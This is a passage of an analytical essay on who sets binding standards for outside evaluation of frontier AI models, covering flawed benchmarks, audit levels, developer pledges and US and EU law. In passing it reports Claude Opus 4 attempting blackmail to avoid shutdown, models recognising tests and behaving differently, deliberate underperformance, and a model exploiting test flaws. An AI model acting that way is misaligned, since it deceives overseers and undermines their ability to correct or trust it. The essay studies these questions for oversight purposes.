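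OpenAI was auditing its own benchmark, and outsiders had already documented some of the broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. On the evidence view, the motive doesn't matter if the flaws are real, and OpenAI published examples that anyone can check.

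OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The next day *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random problems from it. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. One set of tests came from buggy code, so a correct solution would fail. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the firm Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark to promote, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the trials it reviewed.

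In July 2026 OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation to switch to SWE-bench Pro. About five months earlier, an outsider had advised against the switch after a much smaller audit.

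Epoch AI found the errors in FrontierMath, its own benchmark. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample led Epoch AI to estimate that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI is not a frontier developer, but OpenAI, which is one, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

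Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The old version was therefore decent evidence of which models were better at mathematics, but poor evidence of how much mathematics any of them could do. For safety purposes, how much a model can do usually matters more than how it ranks, and a test that marks correct answers wrong makes a model look less capable than it is.

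These cases seem to count against the recognition view, at least as an account of what makes a test adequate. Outsiders and developers alike had accepted SWE-bench Verified, yet about 16% of its problems, and possibly more, were broken. The cases also raise a problem for the evidence view. In January 2026 a conscientious developer would have used SWE-bench Verified, and in March it might well have moved to SWE-bench Pro on OpenAI's advice. If only a valid standard can bind, that developer had no reason to use either, though it could hardly have known this. It seems more sensible to say that a developer should use whichever test the available evidence best supports and stop when the evidence turns against it, but this requires somebody to weigh the evidence.

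### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

Critics of the evidence view can argue that whether a standard binds still seems to depend on recognition. If the science of evaluation were settled, a developer could look up which tests are valid. Because it isn't, some person or group has to decide which evidence suffices, and other people have to accept that decision.

The science is unsettled. In 2024 the AI Security Institute called it "too nascent" for certification, listed as an open question how far quick automated tests can stand in for slower, more expensive ones, and warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Two years later, evaluators who spoke to NPR were no more confident. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that moving from single models to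 systems of several agents adds sources of variation. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, thought it was hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, but he also counted them among the industry's best evidence about safety.

Better science would not remove the problem completely, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would seriously deceive its users. A test catches 80% of such models and never raises a false alarm, and the model passes. The chance that it is deceptive is now

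(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.84 ≈ 4.8%.

A longer test that catches 95% of deceptive models would bring the figure down to about 1.2%. The longer test provides better evidence, but the calculation doesn't show whether 4.8% is low enough to release the model. That depends on how much harm the deception would do, what would be lost by a delay, and who would bear the harm and losses. Nobody actually knows the 20% or the 80%, so people with the same test results can reach different figures before they argue about which figure is acceptable.

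The objection seems right that somebody must decide, but that doesn't mean the decision makes the evidence good. A jury decides whether to convict a defendant, and new evidence can later show that the verdict was wrong. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro was a similar decision, and the engineers who examined the tasks gave good reasons to reverse it. The decision also doesn't have to belong to evaluators as a group. A hospital that buys a model, or a government that has to deal with the consequences of an attack, may have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

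Some disagreements are also about the claim rather than the evidence. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports a 2025 dispute over tests of whether models secretly act against their developers' wishes. The British institute had complained that many of these tests lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In the best-known example, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to switch the model off and was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said it felt important to show people what the risks look like. The study is fairly good evidence that a model can resort to blackmail when it has few alternatives, but poor evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary use. People on both sides could accept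 this without voting on what counts as an adequate test.

### Models that notice they are under test

A test can also stop being valid even if nobody changes it. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, defines "evaluation awareness" as a model's ability to tell testing from real use and adapt its responses accordingly, for instance by behaving more safely. A model that can also deceive could look harmless during testing and behave differently after release. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

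The deception example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that deceptive models learn to recognise the test half of the time, and behave well whenever they do. The test now catches 40% of them instead of 80%. A pass leaves a chance of

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.92 ≈ 13%

that the model is deceptive, up from 4.8%. The developer has followed the standard to the letter, and the same result is worth much less.

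A related problem arises in tests of ability if a model does badly on purpose. The AI Security Institute suggested in 2024 that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular tests. Fixed and public tests are probably the most vulnerable, since descriptions of them can end up in training data, as the SWE-bench problems did. Evaluators could keep their scenarios secret and replace them often, but that would make the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

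Apollo Research wants external evaluators to have deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further, listing evaluation awareness among the reasons that testing only the finished model is not enough. Apollo has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

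Today's results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals. But a standard that specifies a fixed list of tests will probably need frequent revision. A standard could instead require testers to show that the model didn't realise it was being tested. That requirement would stay valid for longer, but somebody would have to judge in each case whether the testers had met it.

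### Why evidence leaves a choice of standards

Poor validity can defeat a widely recognised standard, as it did with SWE-bench Verified. But comparing validity rarely identifies a single replacement, because a test that does well on one kind of validity often does worse on another. The AI Security Institute's automated tests, for example, are quick and broad, but they don't mirror the way people use models. Its expert red-teaming is more natural but narrower, and the experts usually try each scenario only once. Bean and colleagues expect similar trade-offs in benchmarks, and suggest that creators who skip an item on their checklist explain why.

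If Corvane had to choose between a large set of automated tests and a few weeks of expert red-teaming, it could defend either choice on the evidence. It might still have a reason to choose the method other developers use, because readers could then compare its model with theirs. In that case, a community's agreement on one method would improve the evidence, even though the community could just as reasonably have agreed on the other.

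## The view that developers must accept a standard before it binds them

Supporters of this view think that when the evidence supports two methods about equally, the developer should choose between them. They hold that evaluators may publish any standard, but that it is only advice to a developer that hasn't accepted it. One argument for this view is based on consent and how promises work. Another is that nobody can apply a demanding standard without the developer's help, because the developer holds the model and much of the knowledge a tester needs.

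### Promises and joint commitments

If a woman promises to help a friend move house, her neighbour has no duty to help unless he agrees too. By the same reasoning, if Corvane, the invented developer, never agreed to let its testers publish their methods, a few hundred evaluators can't oblige it to do so by agreeing among themselves.

Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment extends this point to groups. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one strides off without a word, the other can rightly object, because they had committed to walking as a pair. Such a commitment arises when people openly express their readiness to do something together. They owe the resulting obligations to each other, so a passer-by has no complaint if the walk breaks up. Neither party can cancel the commitment alone.

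Evaluators who adopt a standard may well be jointly committed in this sense. If Lowfield, the invented evaluator, pledges to publish its methods and then signs a secrecy clause, the other evaluators can complain that it broke its commitment to them, but they can't make the same complaint to Corvane, because it was never a party to that commitment.

The consent argument is strongest where part of a standard is arbitrary. Evidence may show that a week is too short for a serious test, but it will never show that 20 business days are enough and 19 are not. So a developer hardly wrongs anyone by allowing 19 days if it hasn't agreed to 20 and has no legal duty to allow them.

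But many duties don't depend on consent. A mechanic shouldn't return a car with faulty brakes, whether or not he has signed his trade association's code. Corvane likewise shouldn't present a hurried test as strong evidence of safety, because people who rely on the claim could get hurt. The consent argument shows only that evaluators can't create further duties for a developer just by agreeing with one another.

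A developer may also consent without signing anything. Gilbert holds that people can enter a joint commitment without saying "I agree", as when two acquaintances fall into step and keep walking together. If a developer invites testers in on the understanding that they will follow a published standard, and then quotes their report, it has come fairly close to accepting that standard.

### What only the developer has

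Developers' own documents mostly make the practical case. The Frontier Model Forum names three roles for outsiders: *confirmation* (checking the developer's tests and reasoning), *robustness* (applying their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards) and *supplementation* (adding specialists to the internal team).

All three depend on the developer's help. To rerun a test, assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum concedes are often hard to arrange. The Forum also wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and then to receive "only the minimum information necessary". In its view, outside assessments complement internal ones but don't replace them. The Forum describes an arrangement in which the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how much they see,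 though it doesn't argue that outsiders have no right to set standards.

Developers have real security reasons to be cautious about outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model and stolen login credentials. It also describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because of security concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need to do their job. Google supported the project, though evaluators also took part in the workshops behind it. But a developer that would rather not be tested can also use security as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell when this is happening.

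Developers may also know how to get the best performance out of their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better in long hacking exercises when the harness used "compaction", a way of preserving relevant information as a session gets longer. A tester who didn't know this would have underestimated the model. But outsiders have expertise too. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

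The playbook's best example for the access argument comes from Apollo Research, which tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning traces, which record its intermediate steps, showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed this. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo such traces since GPT-5 but could presumably stop.

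OpenAI also thinks a standard should require reports to explain what claim the test supports, which system and harness the evaluators used, how much computing effort they allowed, and how they checked for problems such as leaked answers. All of this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Evaluators would probably ask for much the same, but the list doesn't cover how much notice they get, who pays them, or whether the developer can block publication. The playbook is about designing tests, so the omission may mean little. Still, those conditions would reduce a developer's control, and they would be the hardest to get if every standard needed developers' approval.

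### How much access is feasible?

Two proposals from January 2026 help distinguish what developers can't provide from what they don't want to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines three access levels.

- **AL1** is black-box access, with basic information about the model. Evaluators send prompts and read the answers and reasoning. They can also test versions without safety training and switch off safety filters.
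- **AL2** adds grey-box access and more information. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- **AL3** adds white-box access, so that evaluators can inspect and change the model's internal states, and much fuller information about its training and the developer's own tests.

Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. White-box access was more experimental, and no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's services. These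 judgements rest on public information, so a developer might know of obstacles that outsiders don't.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusions about a company's practices and its models.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
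|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks, mostly through black-box access | Gaps between the company's documents and its actual practice | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 | Spend months with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
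| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, on the assumption that the company may try to deceive them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the highest levels. Some of the co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which would benefit from deeper access. Even so, an AAL-2 audit at around $1 million or more would be a small expense for a leading developer, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

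### Blocking a test doesn't make the standard irrelevant

Suppose the seller of a used car won't let the buyer's mechanic look under the bonnet. The seller never accepted the mechanic's standard for a proper inspection and is entitled to refuse. The buyer can still truthfully say that nobody has inspected the engine, and may decide not to buy the car.

The access argument overlooks this possibility. Corvane can stop Lowfield from meeting a standard that requires grey-box access, but the standard still applies to Lowfield's test, and anyone may say that the test doesn't meet it. The assurance levels are well suited to this, because an auditor can report "limited assurance" even if the developer doesn't agree that more would have been better.

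Whether a developer has done anything wrong depends partly on what was feasible. It would be unfair to blame Corvane in 2026 for not providing an AAL-4 audit that nobody knew how to carry out. A report could still accurately describe the lower level of assurance, much as a doctor can call a diagnosis uncertain when no better test exists. If Corvane refuses something feasible, such as letting evaluators train the model on their own data, critics can fairly blame Corvane as well as label the test as providing less assurance.

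Developers may know why an apparently simple request is dangerous or expensive. That is a good reason to consult them when writing a standard, but it doesn't give them a veto.

However, readers can label a test correctly only if they know what access the testers had. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. A developer that controls publication may be able to omit facts from the report that would lead readers to give the test a poor label.

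### Testing without the developer's help

Outsiders can also test models without asking the developer. Most third-party assessments use only public information and public products. Anyone with an account can look for ways around a released model's safeguards or compare the model with its competitors.

But testing only the commercial product has serious limits. It comes too late to affect the decision to release. Safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent testers from running enough trials for reliable statistics. Testers also can't reach models that a company uses only internally, which may carry risks of their own.

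Outsiders can do much more when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it and examine its internal states. Researchers have used open models to show that white-box methods, which rely on this access, can find harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting misses. However, the weights don't show how the company handles incidents or decides on a release, and they help with a closed model only by showing what a deeper test of it might find.

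Even testing a model through a public interface requires a kind of permission, because users must accept terms of service that often forbid what a safety tester wants to try, such as getting around safeguards. A tester who breaks the terms can lose their account, which can end a project even if the company never sues. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that such terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith research because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

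The group proposed two "safe harbours" as a remedy. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows responsible disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. The group argued that companies' own programmes for researchers weren't an adequate substitute because they aren't independent of the companies' interests.

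A voluntary safe harbour is a form of developer endorsement, so it partly supports the consent view. But the developer endorses much less than a full evaluation standard. It agrees only not to punish testers, who remain free to choose their methods and criticise what they find. If a developer won't promise even this, its complaints about poorly informed outside testing are harder to take seriously.

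### Anthropic's pledge to pause

If acceptance makes a standard binding, it matters how easily a developer can withdraw that acceptance. The best-documented case involves a threshold for action rather than an evaluation standard, but it clearly shows a developer setting rules for itself. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

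Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) dropped that commitment. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead and lacks a strong case that the risk is contained. It would judge for itself whether such a situation had arisen, and in this example it would no longer have to delay once it stopped believing it had a significant lead.

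Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. These are serious reasons, and they also show how weak a pledge is when it depends on one company's continued willingness. Anthropic gave this one up before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to be hardest.

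Gilbert's theory helps explain why this was possible. A company's policy for itself resembles a personal decision, which the person who made it can reverse, whereas ending a joint commitment requires the other parties' agreement. Hobbes argued similarly in the seventeenth century that someone bound only to himself isn't bound, because he can release himself. Anthropic had always described its policy as a living document, so outsiders would have trouble claiming that it had promised them never to change it. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. Revisions can improve a policy, but the company decides whether they do.

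The new policy also sets a standard for outside review, and parts of it are demanding. Reviewers would see a version of Anthropic's risk report with almost nothing removed and would publish their assessment. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise write what they liked, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But the review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, and it chooses the reviewers. In February 2026 it said its current models didn't yet require the review, though it was running pilots.

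### The White House accord

A joint commitment between developers might last longer, because each would answer to the others. The nearest thing to one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process.

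The accord is voluntary and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". On Gilbert's account, Trump could be right in a limited way, since a company that ignored the accord might wrong its co-signatories. A hospital that had bought a model from that company would not be a party to the accord, even though it would have more at stake in the quality of the audit than a rival developer would.

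The content also lacks detail as an evaluation standard. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, which is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, but the four layers don't specify how much time or access the auditor needs. The signatories are to meet regularly and establish standards themselves, which could supply the missing detail. But Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Developers may therefore find it legally risky to solve their collective action problem by agreement.

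By early December 2026 the accord had some deadlines but no record of compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against.

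### Do developers keep the rules they accept?

Defenders of the consent view can reply that imposed rules fail too, and that developers write better rules and keep them more often. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic reports that its policy pushed it to build more accurate filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. It says it applied the safeguards even when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy.

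Anthropic also learned things from experience that an outside committee might not have known. In 2024 it changed the interval between its comprehensive tests from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the old timetable had forced teams to prioritize frequency. The change could well have improved the tests. But a company that only wanted to test less would have made the same change and could have given the same explanation, and outsiders would have had little way to tell the difference.

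A high rate of compliance with accepted rules can also mislead because developers may accept only the rules they would have followed anyway. Suppose outsiders propose ten rules, and Corvane would follow four of them regardless because they take almost no effort. If it accepts those four and ignores the other six, it will have a perfect record on the rules it accepted, even though its acceptance changed nothing. To show that acceptance matters, defenders of this view need cases in which a developer kept an accepted rule that it would otherwise have broken.

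Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 may be such a case, since the company says it developed the filters to comply with its own policy. However, the evidence is Anthropic's own account, and the company adds that it could introduce the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It kept the affordable part of its policy and withdrew the part that might have required it to stop while its competitors continued, which is the situation where outside communities would most need a binding standard.

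Anthropic doesn't claim that developers' consent is the best basis for safety rules. In the policy that dropped the pledge, it wrote that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate. It suggested that in the meantime, independent standards bodies and auditors might do some of this through voluntary arrangements.

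## The view that only public authority can bind developers

To govern every frontier developer, as Anthropic suggested, third parties need power over developers that object. Supporters of the public authority view think only a state has this power. A legislature can impose a testing rule, and a court will enforce it, even if a developer lobbied against the rule and still thinks it is foolish.

### Hart's two conditions

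In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the idea that laws are just orders backed by threats. A gunman can force a bank clerk to hand over money, but the clerk has no obligation to pay him. A taxpayer does have a legal obligation to pay the tax inspector, even if he resents it and would cheat if he could, because the inspector acts under a rule that other officials accept as law.

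Officials need some way to tell which rules are law, and Hart called it the rule of recognition. In Illinois, the rule is roughly that a bill becomes law if both chambers pass it and the governor signs it, unless it conflicts with the constitution or valid federal law. This rule exists because judges and other officials use it and criticise colleagues who don't.

According to Hart, a legal system exists if its officials accept the rule of recognition as a common standard for their work and most people obey the laws the rule identifies, even if only out of fear or habit. Corvane, the invented developer, can therefore reject a testing statute completely and still have a legal duty to follow it.

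The obedience condition applies to the legal system as a whole. Many drivers break the speed limit, but it remains the law because people obey most other laws. A new testing statute could likewise bind developers as soon as it took effect, before any of them had complied.

A community of evaluators could come fairly close to meeting the condition about officials. Its members might agree that a requirement belongs to their standard if it appears in the latest version the AI Evaluator Forum has published. They would also need somebody to settle disputes about whether a test complied, but chess federations settle disputes without a state.

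The community doesn't meet the obedience condition, at least for developers. A chess federation needs obedience only from people who play in its tournaments. Evaluators can obey their own rules about publishing methods, but their rules about time and access work only if developers follow them too. When people ignore one statute, a state can rely on their obedience to its other laws, but evaluators have no larger body of obeyed rules to rely on if most developers ignore theirs.

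Hart also separated whether a rule is law from whether it is good, so his theory supports the public authority view only as a claim about what legally binds developers.

### Kokotajlo's argument from bargaining power

In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo argued to NPR for legal mandates on the basis of power rather than legal theory. He thought evaluators' terms currently came down to "how much dignity they have".

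His point depends on what each side loses if they can't agree. Suppose the invented evaluator Lowfield asks for thirty days with Corvane's new model, and Corvane offers ten. If the talks fail, Lowfield loses access to the model, while Corvane loses a paragraph in its system card that it can probably replace with a similar one from someone else, so Lowfield will usually give way. If a law required an outside evaluation before release, Corvane would have more to lose, because it couldn't launch without reaching an agreement with some evaluator.

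That law wouldn't help Lowfield much if Corvane could satisfy it by hiring whichever evaluator asked for the least, because evaluators would still compete to be undemanding. This is probably why Kokotajlo wants the law to require evaluations and also specify how extensive they should be.

Evaluators might try to get the same result by jointly refusing bad terms. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on independent verification. But developers can bring in newcomers. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for an embedded evaluation partnership, although Accenture already had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. A joint refusal might also raise problems under competition law. Kokotajlo seems right that evaluators bargain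 from a weak position, but a legal mandate may not be the only way to change this, because large customers could also penalise a developer for refusing a proper test.

### How an outside standard can become law

Legislators rarely write technical tests themselves. A standard that outsiders wrote can still acquire legal force in several ways, without a developer's signature.

A statute can use broad terms that later standards make specific. Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Suppose evaluators publish a better method for detecting models that fail tests on purpose, and most serious testers adopt it. If the European Commission, and in a dispute the courts, accept that this method is now the state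 of the art, a developer that keeps using an older and weaker one may be breaking the law. However, developers run many of the most advanced tests, so they will have a lot of influence over what counts as the state of the art.

A developer can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies with Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. A developer that refuses still has the duties in Article 55 and must use some other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

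Public authorities can also do the testing. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers answer much of the argument that evaluators depend on developers for access, and the experts could apply standards that the developer had rejected. But the Commission needs specific grounds to use them, so Article 92 doesn't guarantee an outside test before each launch.

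Another way is incorporation by reference, in which a statute names a private body's document and makes compliance with it a legal duty. Illinois's *Public Act 093-0630*, a 2003 law on public audits, requires financial audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". For compliance audits, it adopts standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, in whatever version is "current at the time the audit is commenced". The institute can therefore change what Illinois law requires without a legislative vote. US federal agencies generally avoid this by incorporating a particular edition.

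A legislature could do the same with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, or it could use another government's standard. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would treat a developer as complying with one of its provisions if, among other things, the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models. This would give a European standard legal force in Illinois, but only for developers that chose it.

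A state can also license evaluators and leave the methods largely to them, which is roughly what California has begun to do.

### Negligence and the missing radios

Courts can draw on an outside standard even if no statute mentions it. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry may lag behind and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

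Suppose criminals use Corvane's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. Corvane replies that it gave outside testers ten days, like everyone else in the industry. A court that follows *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't have to accept that ten days were enough. The hospital could cite a published evaluators' standard as evidence that a longer test was feasible and that Corvane knew about it, but the court wouldn't have to adopt the evaluators' view of reasonable care.

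In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand put the idea into a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, or

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is the probability of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces a risk, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose twenty more days of testing would cost Corvane $5 million and would cut the chance of a $2 billion loss by half a percentage point. The expected saving is 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million, so Corvane was careless to skip the extra days. If they would have cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the saving is $2 million and Corvane was not careless.

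The court would need evaluators to help it estimate that reduction, and nobody can do this very reliably yet. The hospital would also have to prove that the longer test would probably have found the problem and led Corvane to fix it. Such a lawsuit can start only after someone has suffered harm, although the prospect of one may make developers more careful.

### What the laws require, and who writes the criteria

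Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed safety laws for frontier developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that all three use the same core template. The main difference is that only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026.

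| Law | What it requires from outsiders | Who writes the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Signatories of the Code must use external evaluators, with exceptions | Experts whom the AI Office appointed wrote the Code; the Office is developing criteria for evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | The developer writes the safety framework; the Act leaves audit methods to unnamed professional standards |
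| California SB 813 | No audit; the state will designate expert verifiers | A state agency sets the criteria for verifiers, who propose their own tests |
| California AB 1405 | No audit; auditors must register from 2029 | The legislature wrote the rules on auditors' independence |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit | The developer writes its own safety framework |

**The European Union.** Under the Code, a signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the signatory can't find suitable evaluators despite an early search. NPR described outside evaluation as something EU law recommends but doesn't require, which is right for developers that haven't signed the Code. A signatory that ignores its commitment, however, can hardly rely on the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act.

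The requirement has little effect until somebody decides which evaluators are qualified and independent. In July 2026 the AI Office, which oversees this part of the Act, discussed a draft system for scoring evaluators with experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants asked for clarifications and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. On 21 October the AI Office published replies giving its current views, which it might still change. It had selected the organisations partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them may later be scored under the same system.

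Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It applies mainly to developers with revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require that the review take place at the developer's offices. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

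NPR reported about three months after the signing that no law mandated outside evaluations or specified how extensive they should be. This was correct despite SB 315, because an audit under the Act isn't an evaluation of a model. Suppose Corvane's framework provides for two weeks of outside testing before each major launch. The auditor checks whether Corvane did this and whether its internal controls work, but nobody has to check whether two weeks were enough. The framework must describe Corvane's approach to using third parties to assess risks, but the Act doesn't set a minimum for those assessments. Corvane must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but it could truthfully report that they were hardly involved. Kokotajlo would therefore still not have the law he wants in 2028.

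SB 315 does more to protect auditors' independence. Developers can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so if Anthropic wanted Accenture as its auditor in Illinois, somebody would have to decide whether their existing business relationship counted as a financial interest. Personal ties don't disqualify an auditor, but the audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people involved. Such ties are common, and METR disclosed in one report that some staff on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

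The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a serious audit with grey-box access would cost around $1 million or more, so a developer could skip its first audit and pay a fine of about the same amount, though the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

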